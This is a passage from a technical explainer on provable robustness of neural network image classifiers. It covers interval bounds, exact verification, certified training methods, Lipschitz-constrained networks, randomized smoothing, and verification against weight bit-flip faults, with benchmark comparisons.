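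(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂

which is never below 0.1. The interval calculation missed this because it treated the two units as independent. The first unit can be 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.9, and the second can be 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.1.

A fully connected layer with weights W and biases b turns a range with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r. This is exact for a single linear layer, where it matches the worst-case margin of a linear classifier. Errors enter when later layers combine ranges that depend on the same inputs. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness, that these errors grow exponentially with the number of layers.

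Another network can give the same scores and be easy to prove safe. It has one hidden unit, ReLU(x₂ + 1), instead of two, and its score is 2.3 minus twice that unit, which equals 0.3 − 2x₂ for every permitted input. The unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so interval bounds give the exact minimum, 0.1. Whether a quick proof succeeds therefore depends on the network's weights as well as its outputs, and training can favour weights that make proofs easy.

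### Exact verification

The exact minimum was easy to find in the tiny network because neither unit could switch off. A ReLU unit whose input range includes zero may be on or off, and each case gives a different formula for the score. Ten such units can produce as many as 1,024 formulas, and 100 can produce as many as about 10^30.

An exact verifier uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of these cases. It first computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead, usually by tracking how each value depends on the inputs, which gives a tighter bound than intervals do. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each one. It stops when every case has a positive bound, when it finds an input that fools the network, or when time runs out.

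In the worst case, the time needed still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers typically allow 600 to 1,000 seconds per image, and verification of adversarially trained networks usually runs out of time. Mao and colleagues tried ten images on each of their adversarially trained networks and certified none. A timeout leaves open whether an attack exists.

### Training on the bound

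Certified training puts the provable bound into the loss. Let mᵢ be the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of wrong class i. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the objective is

min over w of E[ ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the score in the first tiny network is the lead over a single wrong class, the clean loss is 0.55, the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the interval loss is 0.74. An attack can never find a loss above 0.64, and a valid bound can never give one below it.

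Networks trained on loose interval bounds usually turn out better than those trained on tighter bounds. Researchers attribute this to the smoother loss that intervals produce, since with tighter methods a small change in the weights can make the loss jump.

Training on intervals alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods mix in an adversarial loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

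SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial image. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Their training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's activations just before the final layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose AD-CERT, which compares class probabilities instead:

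(1 − α) × KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on altered image) + α × interval loss

The best α is small. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

### Certified and measured accuracy

The table compares these methods on the same seven-layer architecture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in percent. EDAC refines ordinary adversarial training. The retuned MTL-IBP comes from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

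| Training method | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 / 72.41 / about 0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / about 0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / about 0 |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 / 72.42 / about 0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / about 0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / about 0 |
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
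| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / not given / 64.54 | 54.18 / not given / 35.27 | 39.75 / not given / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

The "about 0" entries are based on ten images each. De Palma tried to verify 500 images on similar adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, 1.2% of images were certified at 2/255 and none at 8/255, while 17.4% were certified on TinyImageNet. Zero is therefore about right for CIFAR-10 but probably much too low for TinyImageNet.

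For the network trained on intervals alone, certified accuracy is within about 0.2 points of accuracy under attack, so its true worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. MTL-IBP, which uses the mixed loss, leaves a gap of 3.3 points at 2/255, made up of inputs on which the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness. However, its certified accuracy is over eight points higher than the interval-trained network's, which clearly justifies the extra uncertainty.

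At 8/255, certified training reaches about 36%, while the best adversarially trained networks, which are far larger and had much more training data, reach nearly 75% under attack. On the same small design, EDAC leads AD-CERT by only about six points under attack but by 25 points on clean images, so at this budget provability mainly reduces accuracy on clean images.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found 93 test images out of 10,000 that none of six certified networks could handle. If the networks had failed independently, there should have been none.

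### How much of the progress is real

There is usually a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, so comparing methods by a single pair of numbers can favour whichever method its developers tuned most carefully. Kaulen and colleagues allowed each method 300 training runs per benchmark and searched for the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy.

After retuning, much of the apparent progress disappeared. At 8/255, retuned IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy, nearly the same as the newest methods, with 50.98% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy to 30.67%, above both methods that use a teacher, though CC-Dist's clean accuracy is still four points higher. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads retuned MTL-IBP by 0.54 points, just above the 0.5-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use for a meaningful difference.

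The comparison between the two teacher methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, depends a good deal on the setup. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.43% in De Palma's own tests, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues reran it with AD-CERT's settings and teacher. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

Most published figures, including the retuned ones, are also somewhat too high because researchers chose the settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search, this time choosing the settings using a fifth of the training images, which they held out from training. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

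A different kind of network may help more at large budgets. SortNet, which limits how fast its outputs can change, has 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 4.5 points above AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at large budgets. But SortNet falls well behind at the smaller budgets in the table, with 56.94% at 2/255.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

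A network's Lipschitz constant K limits how much its score can change per unit of change in the input. If the score is positive and an attacker moves the input by less than score/K, the score must stay positive.

Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a simple upper limit on K. In the first tiny network, each of the two layers can stretch an ℓ2 distance by at most √2, and ReLU never stretches it, so K is at most 2. The score of 0.3 is then safe up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.15. Changing both inputs by 0.1 moves the input a distance of only 0.141, so this argument proves that the whole box is safe, which interval bounds failed to do.

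In most networks, the product greatly overstates the true limit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The limit for the whole network is then 1, and certifying an image takes only one run of the network.

A LipNeXt network with 512 million weights, trained with generated images, has 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). The robust networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged about 76% accuracy under attack at 0.5, so requiring proof still lowers accuracy a great deal at the larger distance. It reduces clean accuracy much less than on the ℓ∞ benchmarks.

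### Randomized smoothing

Interval and Lipschitz proofs depend on the details of the network. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it only counts the classifier's answers on noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that would win most often if the noise were drawn endlessly:

g(x) = the most likely value of f(x + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) means independent bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. If the winning class has probability p > 0.5, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

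R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

The proof works because moving an image slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. A shift of size r can lower the winning class's probability from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the winning class keeps at least 90.8% after a shift of 0.5 and at least 62.8% after a shift of 1. The guarantee ends at a shift of 1.16, because the probability could then fall to 50%.

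The classifier has to work well on very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 on the 0-to-255 scale. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the certified accuracy of an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, for a budget of 0.5 in total absolute change over all colour values. The accuracy was 69.8% after training with noise and 10.2%, the level of guessing, without it. Another option is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it.

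### Why the guarantee needs a confidence level

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier must estimate it from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and allows a failure probability of 0.1%. If roughly 9,930 copies get the same class, a standard statistical formula gives p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. An unlucky sample could still make p look higher than it is, so if someone certified 10,000 images this way, up to about ten certificates could be wrong on average.

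The number of copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the formula gives p ≥ 0.99931, so the radius cannot exceed 1.60 when σ is 0.5. With 100 copies the maximum is 0.75. Using 100,000 copies takes ten times the computation of 10,000 and raises the maximum by only 0.3, to about 1.9.

Sun and colleagues needed an average of 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with standard smoothing on an Nvidia RTX 4090, or about 39 hours for the full test set of 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reduces the sampling by approximating the network as linear near each input and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

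### Results on ImageNet

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed network to set the noise level σ for each image. The certificate then holds only within the distance where both the answer and σ are guaranteed to stay the same. The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 distances. The fixed-noise networks are existing ones that use a diffusion model.

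| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing the noise for each image beats an earlier adaptive method at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 beats both at all three. The more complicated per-image method makes sense only if one system is meant to cover both small distances and a distance of 2.0.

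The largest LipNeXt network, with two billion weights, has 22.4% certified accuracy at a distance of 1, compared with 52.4% for smoothing. But its guarantee has no sampling error, and it needs one run of the network instead of 10,000, so a system that has to answer in milliseconds could use LipNeXt but not standard smoothing.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports an ImageNet test with smoothing in which the answers for 70.06% of images were certified, but only 56.08% were both certified and correct. About one image in seven therefore had a certified wrong answer.

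The distance measure matters as much as the radius. The usual 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. Changing each of them by one level out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, so a smoothing certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover this change, even though nobody would see it. A certificate at 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255, a rotation or a sticker. In tests by Mao and colleagues, certified networks did better than ordinary ones on some kinds of image corruption and worse on others, such as changes in brightness.

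Certified accuracy on a test set does not guarantee the answer for a particular new image. To get that guarantee, the operator has to run the verifier on the image as it arrives. If an attacker has changed the image by no more than the certified distance, the network gives the original the same answer.

Rounding can invalidate a proof, because many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, while a computer rounds after almost every step. If a verifier finds that the correct class always leads by at least 10⁻⁹, but rounding can shift the scores by 10⁻⁶, the program may still give the wrong answer. To prevent this, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allow for rounding in the network itself. A related problem arises in training LipNeXt. Its fast updates leave the matrices slightly off orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues correct them after every pass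 through the data. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than the proof assumed, the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

The proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so changes to the weights need a separate proof. For example, if a bit flip lowered the constant in the tiny network from 0.3 to 0.1, the network's minimum score would fall from 0.1 to −0.1.

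### Whether to insist on proof

Hu and colleagues argue for proof because networks that look robust today may fail against stronger attacks in future. They consider this risk most serious in uses such as driving and medical imaging. Many published defences were later broken, which supports their argument.

But plain adversarial training has held up much better than those defences. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network by only three points. On the small design at 8/255, EDAC's robust accuracy would have to drop by more than six points to fall below AD-CERT's certified 35.84%, and EDAC would still classify 25 percentage points more of the clean images correctly. For a system judged by its average accuracy, EDAC is the better choice unless attacks improve by an unusually large amount.

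On easy tasks, choosing between certified and adversarial training makes little difference. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of images, while adversarial training reaches 98.97% accuracy under attack.

Proof is most useful when the operator can treat certified and uncertified answers differently, for example by acting on certified answers at once and sending the rest to a person. Adversarial training does not allow this because it does not reliably show which answers are safe.

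Published accuracies often assume a slow check, so they may not apply when the check must be fast. In its original tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, MTL-IBP had 63.24% certified accuracy with exact verification, but only 51.35% with a quick bound. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with IBP and MTL-IBP and used only quick bounds, IBP certified 53.21% of images and MTL-IBP 50.09%, reversing their usual order. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

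Zargarbashi and colleagues propose ProxC, which gives a weaker guarantee with much less computation. It uses a quick test of whether an answer is stable, and sets the test's strictness using a sample of ordinary images. The guarantee limits how often, on average over future inputs, the test accepts an answer that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, with the limit set at 5%, ProxC accepted 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing. It needed 51 runs of the network per image, while full smoothing needed 2,000.

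The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if ProxC approves only 56% of them, up to about one approved answer in 11 could be wrong in this sense without breaking the guarantee. The error rate in the test was lower, at 2.29% of all inputs. The 5% is also an average that assumes typical original images, so the guarantee covers an attacker who alters a typical image in the worst possible way, but not one who also searches for images on which the quick test fails. Protecting against an attacker who can choose the image requires a certificate for each input.

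## Proving limits on the harm from altered weights

Certificates that cover changes to inputs assume that the weights are intact. For random faults in the weights, a tester can measure the error under many fault patterns and calculate how far the true average error could be from the measured average. A guarantee against an attacker requires a proof that covers every set of bit flips within the assumed limit. So far, researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks with a single altered weight.

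### A guarantee for the average fault

Suppose a tester draws l fault patterns independently and measures the network's error on the same test images under each. Every result lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. It states that the chance of the measured average being off by t or more is at most

2e^(−2lt²)

Setting this to 1% gives t = √(ln 200 / (2l)), a margin of 23 percentage points for 50 patterns. The network trained on random flips at p = 1% had an average error of 6.36% over 50 patterns, so the inequality guarantees only that its true average error on those images is below about 29%.

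The margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, and 50 draws can miss a rare, very harmful pattern. If the 50 results were close together, the usual standard error would be far smaller, but it is an estimate and cannot rule out such a pattern.

New images add further uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues proved a bound that allows for both the sample of patterns and the sample of images. With n test images and a failure probability of δ,

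true error < measured error + √(ln((n + 1)/δ) / n) × (√l + √n)/√l

The table gives the margins at 99% confidence, with 10,000 test images.

| Fault patterns | Same test images | New images, bound of Stutz and colleagues | New images, simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.0 points | 56.3 points | 24.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 15.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 7.4 points | 3.3 points |
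| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |

The bound of Stutz and colleagues is wider than necessary for an average. Their proof limits the sampling error for each image separately and requires all 10,000 limits to hold at once. It also leaves out a factor of 2 that Hoeffding's inequality allows in the exponent. The last column comes from applying the inequality once to the patterns and once to the images, with half of the 1% failure probability for each. With a million patterns, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the images, so only a larger test set would reduce it much. Stutz and colleagues calculate that 100,000 images would reduce their margin from 4.1 points to 1.7.

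These bounds require independent patterns, but the bits within a pattern may fail together, so the bounds also cover memory whose faults line up in columns, provided the tester draws patterns from that kind of memory. They don't guarantee the accuracy of any particular chip. The average error would be 10%, for example, if one chip in five had an error of 50% and the others made no mistakes.

An average over random faults also doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do by choosing the faults. At p = 1%, the chance that a random pattern includes a particular set of 25 flips is 10^−50, so a million random patterns will almost certainly miss the combination an attacker would use. Even if one pattern did include it, the average would barely change.

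### How many cases a proof must cover

The CIFAR-10 network that Stutz and colleagues used stores about 44 million bits, so there are about 44 million ways to flip one bit and nearly 10^15 ways to flip two. If testing each case on one image took a millisecond, testing all the single flips would take about 12 hours and testing all the pairs about 30,000 years.

For a single bit flip in the weights and a fixed image, testing every possible flip proves the limit on harm, apart from differences in rounding between computers. Proving a limit is much harder if the image can also change, because each altered network needs its own proof over a whole range of inputs.

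Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, introduced BFAVerifier, the first tool to give exact answers when both the network and its input may be altered. An attacker may flip up to a set number of bits in one parameter (a weight or a bias, the constant added to a neuron's sum). The tool tries to prove that no such change makes the network misclassify any image within a given distance of the original.

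### How BFAVerifier works

BFAVerifier saves time by checking the possible values of an altered parameter together. For example, flipping one bit of the stored integer 25 (00011001 in binary) can turn it into 9, 17, 24, 27, 29, 57, 89 or −103. The tool treats the parameter as a symbol that can take any value from 9 to 89, and handles −103 separately because a range that includes both signs gives looser bounds.

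The tool then follows ranges of values through the network, much as input certificates do. Each neuron gets an upper and a lower limit, written as simple formulas of earlier neurons' values, so the tool tracks how values depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues extended DeepPoly, an existing method of this kind, to handle a parameter that is itself a range.

Suppose the altered weight multiplies an activation between 0.9 and 1.1 and adds the result to the correct class's score. The rest of the network gives the correct class a lead of at least 60 quantization steps. The seven bit flips that leave the weight between 9 and 89 are safe, because the lead is then at least 60 + 9 × 0.9 = 68.1. For the flip that changes the weight to −103, the lower bound is 60 − 103 × 1.1 = −53.3, so the bound can't show whether that flip is safe.

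The full procedure is:

1. For each parameter, compute the ranges that contain every value the permitted flips can produce.
2. Bound the correct class's lead over each range. If the bound is not positive, split the range in half and try again, down to single values if necessary.
3. Collect the parameters that remain undecided. If there are none, the proof is complete.
4. Give the remaining cases to an exact solver. Each possible altered value gets a yes-or-no variable, and exactly one of these variables must be "yes". The solver searches for an image and an altered value that together produce a wrong answer.

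If the solver shows that no such combination exists, the network is safe for that range of images. If it finds one, the attack would work. The exact step works for ReLU networks, but its running time can grow exponentially. For networks with smoother activation functions, such as the sigmoid, BFAVerifier can use only the bounds.

Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 GPU-hours to check a sample of parameters from 8-bit networks using ranges of altered values, compared with 488 when they ran DeepPoly separately for every possible altered value. Both methods proved almost exactly the same parameters safe.

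### What BFAVerifier proved

The largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full has about 129,900 parameters and classifies MNIST digits. It appears to be the largest network with a published proof of this kind. ResNet-18 has about 90 times as many weights.

The table combines the results for this network and a similar one with 109,700 parameters. It covers 20 images per network, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of each, and limits of one, two and four bit flips in a single parameter. The image changes are presumably measured on the 0-to-255 scale. Every case was safe before any bits flipped.

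| Permitted change to each pixel | Cases | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

Computing the bounds took about 12 minutes per case for unchanged images and 34 minutes when pixels could change by 2. The first row is a modest result, because trying every flip on these images would take at most about 21 million runs of a small network. The method adds most in the other two rows, but even a pixel change of 4 leaves more than a third of the cases undecided.

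A network can be vulnerable even when almost all of its parameters are proven safe, because an attacker needs only one unsafe parameter. In an 8-bit network with 52,460 parameters, the bounds proved 99.9% of them safe, but for each of the 20 test images, flipping a single bit could change the network's answer.

The results were much worse on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One tested property is that the network should advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Zhang and colleagues tested 165 combinations of network, property and number of flips, all of them safe without flips. They proved 14 safe, found a harmful flip in 133 and ran out of time on 18. Averaged over the networks for each property, the bounds still ruled out harm from flips in 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters.

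These failures are still useful because BFAVerifier lists every parameter it could not clear, so an operator can protect only those. If the bounds clear 99.8% of 129,900 parameters, about 260 need error correction or an integrity check. However, the list applies only to images near the one tested. Another image may depend on other parameters, so the operator has to combine the lists for all the inputs that matter.

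Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with up to 6.06 million parameters, but checked only a sample of at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. This gives a good estimate of how many parameters are safe, but it doesn't prove anything about the whole network. They describe how to extend the method to convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, but expect looser bounds because the same weight applies at many positions in the image.

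The proof's biggest limitation is that it covers changes to only one parameter. The attacks that ruined 8-bit classifiers flipped 10 to 25 bits across several layers. The largest fully checked network has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters, and bounding them all at the same speed would take more than four years per image. The proof also assumes that nobody alters the floating-point scale that turns each layer's integers back into weights, but CoarseHammer targets this kind of number.

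### Small changes to every weight

Other certificates allow all the weights to change at once, but only slightly. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calculates a distance ε for each input such that the answer stays the same if every weight in a chosen layer moves by up to ε. The method bounds each class's score with linear formulas and searches for the largest ε that keeps the correct class ahead. Adding interval bounds lets it handle changes in several layers.

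Suppose the activations entering the last layer add up to 10. Changing every weight in that layer by ε can then lower the correct class's score and raise another class's score by 10ε each. If the correct class leads by 1, it stays ahead for any ε below 0.05. Later layers can magnify changes to earlier weights, so the certified ε is usually smaller for earlier layers.

This budget suits bit flips poorly, because a flip may change one weight a lot and leave the others unchanged. In a layer with weights from −0.1 to 0.1, flipping a sign bit moves a weight by about 0.101, twice the certified distance. If that weight multiplies an activation of 0.5, the lead falls by only 0.05 and the answer doesn't change. The certificate doesn't cover this harmless flip because most of its budget allows for changes to the other weights.

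The same certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same under any combination of flips in the six lowest bits of every 8-bit weight in the layer, because those flips can change each weight by at most 63 steps, or 0.0496. A designer could protect the top two bits in hardware and use this kind of certificate for the rest, but the method would have to cover all the layers together.

Quantization is a more natural application of the certified distances because it changes every weight slightly, rounding each by up to half a step. Weng and colleagues use the distances to limit how far quantization may move the weights, and report better accuracy on new data than with methods that ignore the network's sensitivity to weight changes.

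### Training for easier certificates

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, put a similar bound into the training loss:

ordinary loss + λ × largest possible loss of lead + μ × size of the weight matrices

The middle term is the margin penalty for weight changes that Tsai's team also added to adversarial training. The last term penalises large sums of absolute weights because these can widen the gap between training and test accuracy. λ and μ set the strengths of the two penalties.

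A four-layer MNIST network trained with ε = 0.01 withstood a gradient attack on its weights much better than one trained normally. The area under its curve of accuracy against attack size was about twice as large, and training took about as long as usual. Adversarial training with the same weight attack was not effective. Tsai and colleagues measured accuracy under attack but did not count certified images, so their experiments show that the bound is a useful penalty but not how many answers it can certify.

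No published method appears to train a network so that bit-flip certificates become easier to obtain. Random bit error training and its adversarial version lower the loss only on flips sampled or found during training. Interval training minimises a bound over all permitted changes to the input, but not to the weights.

Tsai and colleagues' penalty might be a starting point for bounding the harm from a single flip. It multiplies ε by the sum of the activations entering a layer, because every weight may change. A single flip changes one weight, which multiplies only one activation in a fully connected layer, so the penalty could use the largest activation instead of the sum, and the size of a sign flip instead of ε. The resulting bound would take little compute, but it might still be too loose in deep networks.

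### Networks built from lookup tables

Changing the network's structure can limit the damage without a verifier. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) study networks that use small lookup tables instead of weights. Each table uses its K input bits as an address and returns the bit stored there. Training sets the stored bits. In the final layer, each table votes for or against one class, and the class with the most votes wins.

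A table with six binary inputs has 64 entries. Flipping one entry changes the table's output only when the inputs match that entry's address, which happens one time in 64 if all addresses are equally common. In an ordinary network, a changed weight affects the result whenever the activation it multiplies is not zero. The error in a table's output is also at most one bit, and the tables share no scale factor whose corruption could affect a whole layer.

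This structure gives a simple worst-case limit for the final layer. Each flipped entry there changes at most one vote, so a class that leads by nine votes still wins after any eight flips. The limit weakens quickly with depth, because a flip in an earlier layer can change several votes. If each table's output feeds six tables in the final layer, for example, one flip in the layer before can change six votes. Bacellar and colleagues do not calculate such limits for whole networks, and their results are averages over random flips.

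On four small tasks, including digit and spoken-keyword recognition, the lookup-table networks lost an average of about 2% accuracy with a tenth of their stored bits flipped, and about 8% with a fifth flipped. Standard floating-point networks did no better than chance with 1% of bits flipped. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of lookup tables, because the standard networks apparently had no fault-aware training. An ordinary 8-bit network trained with clipping and random bit errors lost little accuracy at the same 1% rate.

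Bacellar and colleagues also derive formulas for the expected error in a single neuron, which need no sampling. For weights stored as B-bit integers, one of the two terms in the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × the sum of the squared inputs

They conclude that lower precision makes networks more resilient. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes this term 257 times smaller, but most of that reduction is a change of units, because the integers cover a range 16 times smaller. Relative to the square of that range, the error is about the same. The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues also found fewer harmful flips in 4-bit networks than in 8-bit ones (two cases against six) when pixels could change by 2.

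The lookup-table network for MNIST takes up 6 KiB, and the floating-point version 795 KiB. The lookup-table network therefore has far fewer random flips at the same bit error rate, but an attacker with a fixed number of flips can alter a larger share of it. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large image classifiers or language models.
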